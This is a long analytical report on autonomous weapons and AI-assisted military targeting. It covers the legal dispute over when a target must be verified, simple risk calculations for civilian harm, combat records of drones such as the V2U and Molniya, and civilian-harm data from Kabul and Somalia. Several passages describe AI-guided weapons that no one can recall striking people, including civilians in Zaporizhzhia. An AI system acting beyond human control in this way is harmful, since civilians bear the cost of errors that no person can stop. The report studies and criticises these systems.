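Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognizes targets by their appearance. In normal use, the pilot picks a type of target and assigns each bomb a specific target of that type. In 2019 Rafael left it to customers' rules of engagement whether a bomb that couldn't find its assigned target might attack another, and it mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. A change of software or orders could therefore let a bomb assigned to one tank look for any tank. The Patriot air-defence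 system already has such a switch (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). In manual mode an operator fires at the target that the system has selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself.

A UN group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been trying to define lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) from December 2025 provisionally described one as a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This wording excludes the first two weapons in the table and covers the last two. Commanders could interpret "group" broadly, though. A column of 12 parked tanks is clearly a specific group, but a commander might also describe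 every tank in a valley as one.

### What a target profile leaves out

A sensor can measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, but it cannot directly detect whether something is a military objective. The target profile therefore has to describe the target by properties the sensor can measure.

Suppose a commander wants to keep an armoured brigade from reaching a town by morning, and decides to do so by destroying its tanks. Her weapon looks for features that a model learned from pictures of tanks. The order to attack "tanks" leaves out her reason for wanting them destroyed, and the learned features are an imperfect sign that something is a tank. A burnt-out wreck may match them, and so may another unit's tank heading home for repairs.

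The gap is smaller for radars because the Harpy identifies an air-defence radar by its signal, the same feature that defines the category its operators approved. A visual model relies on what Sari calls proxy features, so its reliability depends on how closely these correspond to the facts that make an object a lawful target.

Some mismatches are recognition errors, which better sensors and training can reduce. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon sent against utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. By contrast, a target profile built on the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship.

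Better recognition doesn't help when an object's legal status changes but the object itself doesn't. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying only civilians. An autonomous weapon could identify the bus perfectly and still attack it after it has returned to civilian use. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A UN arms conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

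People are harder still to identify as lawful targets, because a soldier's status can change within seconds. A man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as a man lifting a rifle to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because according to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and warns that using them in swarms could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

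Such a ban would not remove the problem entirely. A weapon could still attack a tank after its crew has climbed out with a white flag, because the tank still matches the weapon's target profile.

A profile also normally describes the target and not its surroundings, so a rocket launcher that pulls up beside a clinic matches as well as it did in an empty field. To take the clinic into account, the weapon would need a second description, of clinics or of people nearby, and a rule for what to do when it detects them.

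Soldiers make many of these mistakes too, and an artillery crew firing from 20 kilometres away can't see anyone surrender. But a person who sees the target can notice something that nobody thought to put in the instructions. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to a strike unless something intervenes.

### When verification has to be complete

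The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the duty to verify a target ends. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon needs no human involvement after activation, so people have to make that judgment before they activate it. (Activation can come later than launch if an operator flies the weapon to the area first.) The ICRC therefore treats every strike as an attack that began at activation. It finds support in the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone sets it off.

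On this view, commanders must satisfy themselves beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee.

Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular object the weapon will hit, and at activation there is no such object yet. People can't confirm that a vehicle is a launcher before anything has found the vehicle. The last of his four elements of verification, singling out the actual target, must therefore come after activation, and in an autonomous weapon the machine performs it. He thinks the ICRC must either hold that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful, which it doesn't believe, or accept that machines may carry out part of the legal assessment.

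Staff can also know what kind of target a weapon will hit without knowing which one. If they know that everything in a stretch of sea that matches a certain sonar profile is an enemy submarine, they know that whatever the weapon hits will be one. The ICRC's approach works in such cases, and its proposed limits on targets, time and area would make these cases more common. But the weapon still has to match the sonar signal correctly, so Sari is right that some verification takes place after activation.

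The two sides' positions are also closer than they first appear. The ICRC says that attackers must keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It also says that advance instructions alone are not enough.

The disagreement between the ICRC and Sari matters most in areas that soldiers and civilians share, such as a road used by both army lorries and refugees. Under the ICRC's test, a commander who can't vouch for every possible strike must not activate the weapon. Sari would allow it if the weapon can distinguish the lorries well enough or refer the question to a person. He would even let a machine perform all four elements if it meets the required certainty and the military advantage lost by waiting for people would outweigh the protection gained. His test therefore depends on the weapon's recognition rate under battlefield conditions. A commander may not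 have that rate, and without it she has no good answer to the ICRC's objection.

### Sari's two configurations

Sari uses two examples to show how much of the duty can pass to the machine. The first is the Harpy. People complete the legal characterization before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assembling the library of signals and setting how close a match must be. In the air, the weapon gathers some of the information, checks it against the library and selects a radar. Its share of the work is modest because the signal defines the category and the weapon strikes as soon as it has confirmed a match.

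The second example is a weapon like the SPICE-250, but with much more freedom than it normally has. People approve two categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, and set an order of priority. The weapon then searches an area, classifies the vehicles it detects, ranks them, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen vehicle until impact.

Here the machine does more, because it has to recognize the target from learned visual features instead of a defining signal. It also has to keep tracking the right vehicle between detection and impact. If a self-propelled gun drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the weapon must not treat them as the same vehicle.

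Sari also worries about learning. Rafael says that its weapon learns a target's features before the strike, which could give people a chance to test the result. If the software adjusted its own profile or threshold after that, it would change the definition of the target that people had approved. The ICRC goes further and considers a weapon that changes this way during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any setting.

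### Proportionality when nobody knows the target

The same disagreement extends to proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it, so if the weapon itself finds the target, the rule applies only after activation. The ICRC wants commanders to weigh the two before activation, for every strike that could happen.

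Suppose a mobile radar moves among five sites and is equally likely to be at each. Four are in open country, and the fifth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. The average forecast is four deaths, which a commander might accept to destroy the radar, but the forecast for any one site is either zero or 20.

Under the ICRC's test, the commander has to consider the fifth site separately. If 20 deaths would be excessive, she has to exclude that site from the search area or use a different weapon. A seeker that detects only radar signals can't detect a block of flats, which emits none, so the weapon can't correct the problem in flight.

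Sari sees three ways to comply after activation:

- **Ask a person.** The weapon sends back what its sensors detect, and someone does the weighing. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- **Let the weapon weigh.** Sari doubts that current AI can make the contextual judgments the rule demands.
- **Break off.** The weapon abandons the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so it never has to weigh anything.

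Breaking off an attack requires the least advanced technology, but it makes the weapon less useful because an enemy could protect a launcher by parking it next to a farmhouse. The weapon also needs sensors that can detect civilians. Sari notes that avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder than avoiding harm to people.

The ICRC accepts that a commander may count the military advantage of several radar strikes together when weighing it against civilian harm, if the strikes all serve one attack on an air-defence system. Otherwise the commander must justify each possible strike by what it would achieve alone.

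### How a launch-time judgment ages

An area that is free of civilian vehicles at launch may not stay that way. If vehicles that match the target profile enter at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is:

**P = 1 − e^(−r × t)**

With an invented rate of 0.5 an hour, or one vehicle every two hours on average, the chance grows like this:

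| Time since launch | Chance that at least one has arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 2.5 hours | 71% |

A commander who checked the area carefully before launch has good reason to trust that check ten minutes later, but after two hours it is more likely than not out of date. Enlarging the area has the same effect as waiting longer. If traffic is equally dense everywhere, doubling the area doubles the rate, and the chance that the check is out of date reaches 63 percent after one hour instead of two.

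The weapon may never detect a vehicle that arrives. If it finds and attacks one in ten arriving vehicles, the chance that it hits at least one is about 1 percent in ten minutes and 10 percent in two hours.

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently, but refugees often travel in convoys, and the attack itself may cause them to flee. A rate that staff measured on a quiet morning could then be far too low by the afternoon, and the true risk would rise faster than the table shows.

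The risk of hitting a civilian vehicle also depends on how many real targets are in the area. Suppose the weapon attacks the first match it finds, and each hour it would come across an average of two real tanks and 0.5 civilian vehicles that match its target profile. The first match will then be civilian 20 percent of the time (0.5 ÷ 2.5). If most of the tanks have left and the weapon finds only 0.5 an hour, that share rises to 50 percent. If the intelligence was wrong and there were never any tanks, everything the weapon hits will be a mistake, and it will search longer before hitting anything.

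### Missiles that can't react either

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that ordinary missiles have the same weakness. A cruise missile may fly towards a building for an hour, and it won't turn away if a bus full of children stops outside. Few people think this makes cruise missiles unlawful.

A missile sent to fixed coordinates is like a searching weapon in that conditions can change after launch, but the attackers know which building the missile will hit. They can keep a drone above that building, count the people who go in and estimate the harm. They can't know how that one place will change during the flight. With a searching weapon, they would have to foresee changes everywhere in the area for as long as the search lasts. The ICRC makes a similar distinction, saying that these difficulties don't arise, or not to the same degree, when the user picks a specific target,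 time and location.

However, a weapon that searches for its target can be safer when the target moves. A missile sent to a rocket launcher's old position will explode there regardless of what has replaced the launcher, while a weapon that must find a launcher before attacking may correctly find none. The Harpy's automatic abort offers a similar safeguard, although it also lets a radar crew save itself by switching off the radar.

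The added risk then depends largely on what the weapon does when it finds nothing. If it destroys itself harmlessly after a few minutes near the launcher's last known position, it has avoided the missile's mistake at little extra risk. If it widens its search, the risk to everyone else in the area grows again. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may have required the commander to choose a weapon that let someone look at the target before impact, if using one was feasible.

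## How autonomous weapons have performed in combat

A commander deciding whether to launch a weapon that searches for its own target can't learn from the public record how often such weapons have hit the wrong thing. To judge even one strike, investigators must establish whether an operator was steering the weapon, what it was searching for and what it hit, and they can rarely establish all three.

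### Weapons with narrow jobs

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a warship. In automatic mode, it detects a fast object heading for the ship, calculates from the object's speed and course whether it is a threat, and fires if it is. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

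The gun has also hit friendly ships and aircraft. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx kept firing at a target drone it had already hit, and its rounds killed an officer on another American ship. During the Gulf War in 1991, a frigate's Phalanx fired at chaff, the metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Leaving the gun on standby can be worse. In 1987, the crew of the USS Stark had left their Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

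The evidence on these accidents is strong because the victims were on the same side as the gun and their navies investigated. Accidents are rare largely because almost no civilian aircraft fly low and fast straight at a warship and the crew can switch the gun off, rather than because the software is sophisticated. ARI, an American AI policy group, says engineers can trace why these older systems fired because they follow fixed rules. A neural network trained on images has no such rules to trace.

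Israel's Harpy also has a narrow task, since few objects other than military radars emit the signals it is programmed to seek. But it explodes in enemy territory with no operator watching, so an error would be much harder to notice. There is little public evidence of how it has performed. India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli loitering munitions in May 2025, but according to most accounts these were Harops, related drones that have a camera and an operator.

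Two strikes by the American HARM missile show some of what can go wrong. In 1999 a HARM that NATO had fired at a Yugoslav radar hit a house on the edge of Sofia, in Bulgaria. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired one at a radar that had locked on to his aircraft, and it hit an American Patriot battery. In both cases a pilot launched the missile at a particular signal, so the missile did not select its target autonomously. A Harpy could still hit a friendly radar if its library contained a radar type that both sides used.

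### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that in 2020 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, an exploding quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

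The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone on its own, though many news reports took its account to mean that a machine had done so for the first time. It described no particular attack in which the drone chose a target, and it identified nobody whom the drone had killed. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that a pilot was in control. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company's own advertising had mentioned autonomous attack.

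Photographs of wreckage are good evidence that a Kargu-2 drone was in Libya, but the drone can fly with or without an operator, and its wreckage looks the same either way. The evidence that it attacked without an operator is weak.

### Why jamming moves the steering onto the drone

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by live video. A jammer near the target drowns out the radio link, most effectively in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is close to the jammer and so low that hills and buildings weaken its own signal. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before impact.

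Cheap jammers have let defenders disable drones without firing far more expensive interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Attackers can counter jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry. The other option is terminal guidance, in which software on the drone steers it over the last stretch of its flight.

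CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with a foam and plywood airframe, follows a target. The operator marks the target on the screen and locks on. The software then tracks that patch of the video image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, even if the link to the operator fails.

The software on these ordinary Molniyas tracks contrast and movement but doesn't recognize what it is following, so it will pursue whatever the operator marked, whether a tank or a tractor. The drone is therefore only semi-autonomous.

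Both armies use this kind of onboard AI in large numbers. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Russian Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, and says that all mass-produced Molniyas now carry basic AI functions. ScheerPost's *The Algorithm's Massacre* (2026) quotes The New York Times on Ukrainian drones that can chase and strike a target after lock-on "with no further human involvement", including the Bumblebee and drones fitted with a module called Underdog. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment says that drones increasingly complete their missions after jamming has cut the link.

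### What the reported hit rates measure

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that onboard guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets to about 70 to 80 percent, from 10 to 20 percent. Going from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones needed for one hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. The starting figure may be too low, since analysts at RUSI estimated the same year that 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's piloted drones reached their targets.

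Neither army publishes strike records that would let outsiders check these numbers, and drone makers have an interest in reporting high ones. Still, it is easy to believe that hit rates rose, since a drone that keeps steering should hit more often than one that has lost guidance.

A hit rate measures how often drones strike what their pilots locked on to. If a pilot locks on to a civilian van, wrongly believing it is carrying ammunition, and the drone destroys the van, the strike counts as a hit.

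Russian claims about the Lancet, a more expensive loitering munition, show why manufacturers' accounts need checking. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and one operator said he can switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of a strike on a sea drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering than AI guidance.

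### The Russian V2U

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those it intercepted in October and November had no means of outside communication.

The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could redirect or recall these later drones. It doesn't prove that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The software is more informative on that point, since the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds and labels objects in images, on a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin.

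Even so, analysts disagree about what this equipment does. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes a Ukrainian analyst who described the V2U's machine vision as a "self-guiding warhead" for the last part of the flight. That is a more limited function than searching an area and selecting a target.

In the most alarming reported incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us are said to have left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group of drones choosing a target. But the drones Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have directed the attack. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognize one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

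There is less evidence for claims about newer Russian drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general saying that the Shahed MS001 identifies targets and "selects the highest-value one". This may be true, but finding the Nvidia computer in the wreckage doesn't prove it, because the same computer can run simple terminal guidance. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* notes that the first Shahed found with an AI module, in June 2025, also had a radio control system.

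### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick its exact target, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching the station, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

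Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives reasons to think no one was steering the drones that attacked the city. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six were flying together, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The data on the computer from the fatal strike were not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They also said the code showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

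Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The code is better proof, for the same reason as with the Shahed. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were genuine, but outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian officials and experts for information about the software. The reporters saw two other drones from the city, and their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence is still much stronger than what the UN panel had in Libya.

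The case is less clear evidence about machine errors. According to The Insider, the drone failed to navigate round a building; it apparently didn't mistake a person for a propane tank. Russian operators had already chosen the petrol station, and local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks. If so, even a drone that worked perfectly would have hit a civilian object, because people had sent it there.

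Without a radio link, no pilot could turn the drone away from the people near the wall. Those people may also have had less warning, because drone detectors typically listen for radio signals. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned in 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in the city on a large scale and that drone detectors didn't work on them.

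Experts quoted in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe the three deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar made a narrower claim, that this would be the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Her wording is safer because so little is known about the V2U's earlier attacks.

### Has Ukraine stopped requiring an operator?

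In March 2026, Livingstone asked Ukrainian drone companies how far they trusted recognition software. In the Air Force Times version of the article, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, every company that spoke to the reporter said it always left the final strike decision to a person. A representative of one, Aero Center, said this was meant to protect civilians.

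Developers struggled with camouflage. Netting and branches break up the outline a model has learned, so the software misses real vehicles. Developers could make it accept weaker matches, but it would then mistake more farm machinery and burnt-out wrecks for targets. A pilot can use other clues, such as fresh tracks leading into a treeline, and can fly on when the picture is unclear.

Practice has changed since then, though it is hard to say how much. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) still described drones that pilots flew by hand until the last stretch. Valle thought full autonomy was possible but hardly desirable for the military. In late July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. According to Meduza, the tests took place in Russian-occupied Crimea,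 and no deaths from them have been reported.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses, as unconfirmed, a claim published on 10 June that fully autonomous drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. If the claim is true, the companies' descriptions of their own products in March could still have been accurate, since an army can test something that its suppliers don't sell as standard.

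By October, Radio Svoboda had run an article on the Ukrainian forces titled *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it. Already without an operator") (Мартищенко). But the person quoted in a summary of the article describes AI that spots a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and guides the drone with a square on the screen. The AI in this account seems to assist a pilot rather than replace one. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee can pick out a target using a stored database and can work with or without a pilot, but this too describes what the system can do rather than how units normally use it.

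Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that choose targets, and Russia has probably used them in repeated attacks. There is no good evidence that Ukraine routinely uses them.

Ukrainian developers may automate the interception of Russian attack drones sooner. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the drone developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk says thousands of automated systems could be in place by the end of 2026, while a deputy defence minister says only that Ukraine has partly implemented the technology in some devices. An attack drone in the air has no crew and looks unlike most civilian objects, so intercepting one is closer to the Phalanx's task than to finding lorries in a village.

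### Losing the link and the ability to abort

ARI regards lost communications as both the strongest military case for autonomy and the situation in which autonomy is most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weapon. The danger depends on how long the weapon flies after a person could last have stopped it.

If a piloted drone loses its link 500 metres from a lorry and flies on at 25 metres per second, its operator cannot recall it for the last 20 seconds. A V2U without a modem cannot be recalled at any time after launch, which would mean 40 minutes on a 40-kilometre flight at 60 kilometres an hour. If one civilian vehicle arrives in the target area every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives while the drone cannot be recalled is about 0.3 percent for the piloted drone and 28 percent for the V2U.

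Even twenty seconds without a pilot's control can matter. A pilot who has locked on to a lorry may see a child climb out just as enemy jamming, meant to protect the lorry, cuts the video feed. The pilot, who was the only person who could have spared the child, can then no longer stop the strike. The commander can't plan precisely for this because the enemy decides where and when to jam.

Programmers could make the drone abort its attack whenever it loses contact with its operator, but any jammer would then protect everything around it, which is the problem onboard guidance was meant to solve. If the drone continues instead, the operator can no longer fulfill the duty to call off a mistaken attack, and the attack will go ahead unless the software can recognize the mistake.

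### Why wrong hits seldom enter the record

A pilot normally loses the drone's video when the link drops. If the drone then follows the wrong vehicle, the pilot knows only that it didn't come back. A second drone may be filming from above, but it may also be jammed or too far away to show what the first one hit. A drone with no radio never sends back any images.

Suppose 100 drones lose contact after lock-on, and 70 hit the right vehicle, 20 hit the ground and 10 hit the wrong vehicle. If another drone films half of these attacks, the unit will see about five of the hits on the wrong vehicle. It may count the rest as misses, or as successes if smoke rises from roughly the right place.

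A drone's wreckage usually lies on the other side of the front, and the people who find it often can't tell whether the drone chose the wrong target, the pilot marked the wrong one, or someone intended to hit a civilian car. Each side also has reasons to prefer one explanation. A mistaken strike on a wrecked tank or an empty shed leaves no victims, so probably nobody will investigate it.

Investigators need the drone's software and stored data to tell these cases apart, and an explosion tends to destroy both. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the computer from the fatal strike held unencrypted data. Russian engineers can correct both faults in later versions, which would leave investigators with less to examine.

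## Does AI-assisted targeting reduce civilian harm?

Outsiders rarely learn when AI-assisted targeting goes right, either. If software leads an officer to take a school off a target list, the school stays standing and nobody reports it. We therefore can't count the civilians AI has saved and compare them with those it has helped to kill. The best argument that it reduces harm has four premises:

1. People make grave targeting errors without AI.
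2. Software can check more information than people can.
3. Better checking prevents civilian harm.
4. Commanders will use the gain to be more careful, and not only to strike faster.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians in an attack at the airport. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla that officers believed was part of the next attack. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

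General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the previous 36 hours, his staff had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, with repeated mentions of a white Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that they linked to Islamic State and were watching with as many as six drones. They followed the car for eight hours, and in the afternoon they saw men loading it with what they took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it two minutes later.

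The strike team had reported two adult men at the scene. When they reviewed the video, they found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. They had been wrong about the car but right about the compound, since someone fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later.

McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to study the normal pattern of life. The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Watching for longer doesn't remove it, because each new stop or bag can seem to fit the original suspicion.

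Said also called the strike "very unique" and advised against drawing wider lessons from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* called that advice hard to accept. The wider record supports RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), which called the causes "all too familiar": the military mistook an aid worker for a fighter and didn't see children outside the frame of the video.

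### How people misidentify targets

Much of that record comes from CNA, a research organization that works for the US military and has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA (2018) found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification. The forces had assumed that civilians who died had been near a real target. In 2011, for example, soldiers in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four. The New York Times found a similar case in the Pentagon's files on Iraq. In 2015, American forces struck a building in Ramadi after seeing a man drag into it an "unknown heavy object" that turned out to be a child.

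All of CNA's incidents involved civilian harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often human targeting goes wrong. They show that people make grave errors without AI, and that having a person fire the weapon doesn't reliably prevent such errors.

CNA concludes that safeguards have to cover the whole targeting process, not only the decision to fire. In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Video analysts at another site told the crew they could see children, but the warning never reached the ground force that decided to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. Software that detected the children would only have repeated what the analysts had already told the crew, unless it had also alerted the ground force.

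From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan moved more of its checking to the planning stage. It studied normal civilian activity and placed snipers in advance, so that troops under fire would rely less on air strikes. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and then kept falling, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), another CNA report. CNA found that the changes did not appear to hinder missions, but it had helped develop them, so it was partly judging its own work. This is still the best evidence that better checking prevents harm, although the changes didn't involve AI.

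### What software might have noticed

Lewis and Ilachinski propose several AI tools for catching such errors. One would use object detection like Maven's to alert a drone crew when people enter the target area. Another would compare recent images with those used for the collateral-damage estimate and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building. A third would warn a crew if it had mistakenly started following a different vehicle.

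In Kabul, an alert about people in the courtyard would have had to come in the two minutes between the car's arrival and the strike. It would also have needed clear video, and *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites the inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

A more promising clue came much earlier. At 9:35 a.m. the Corolla stopped at the aid organization's office. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military counted visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence of a threat, but had no matching process for visits that suggested a person was harmless. Software with a map of aid offices could have flagged this stop more than seven hours before the strike. That wouldn't have cleared Ahmadi, but it would have given staff a reason to find out who he was. (The claim that AI might have caught the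 Minab error also depends on comparing a target with outside records.)

Software is safer for flagging possible problems with a strike than for nominating targets. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned strikes have unseen civilians nearby. The software flags 16 of them and also 98 of the other 980 strikes, so only 14 percent of its alerts are correct. A target list with that accuracy would be indefensible, but a false alert usually causes only a delay and a second look. The four dangerous strikes that the software misses are no more dangerous than before, provided that crews keep checking for civilians themselves.

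AI could also have made matters worse in Kabul. A program told to search for white Corollas would have found many, and each match might have looked like new evidence. Lewis and Ilachinski reasoned in hindsight about what AI might have done, and didn't test any AI on the footage.

Experience with drones is a reason for caution about AI-assisted targeting. Many people expected drones to spare civilians because they offered sharp video, small warheads and hours of observation. But CNA reports that in Afghanistan their rate of civilian-casualty incidents was ten times that of crewed aircraft. It attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and commanders who trusted the drones' precision so much that they adopted inadequate procedures. The comparison covers one period of one war, and drones may have flown different missions, but it shows that better surveillance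 doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published with The Intercept in November, Shabibi (2026) tried to compare civilian harm before and after the US military introduced AI. The military brought Maven, whose models had been trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, and the last is derived from them.

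| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it increased harm. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes.

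Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If average deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the increase in average deaths per strike.

Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. But other changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

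More recent events suggest the same. Trump loosened the rules again in 2025, and the United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year. That was more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to a count by the think tank New America cited in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). Maven was introduced more than seven years earlier, so its introduction can't explain the jump, although newer versions may have contributed.

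The rise in harm per strike could also be due to chance. The reported proportions correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a difference this large would occur roughly one time in four.

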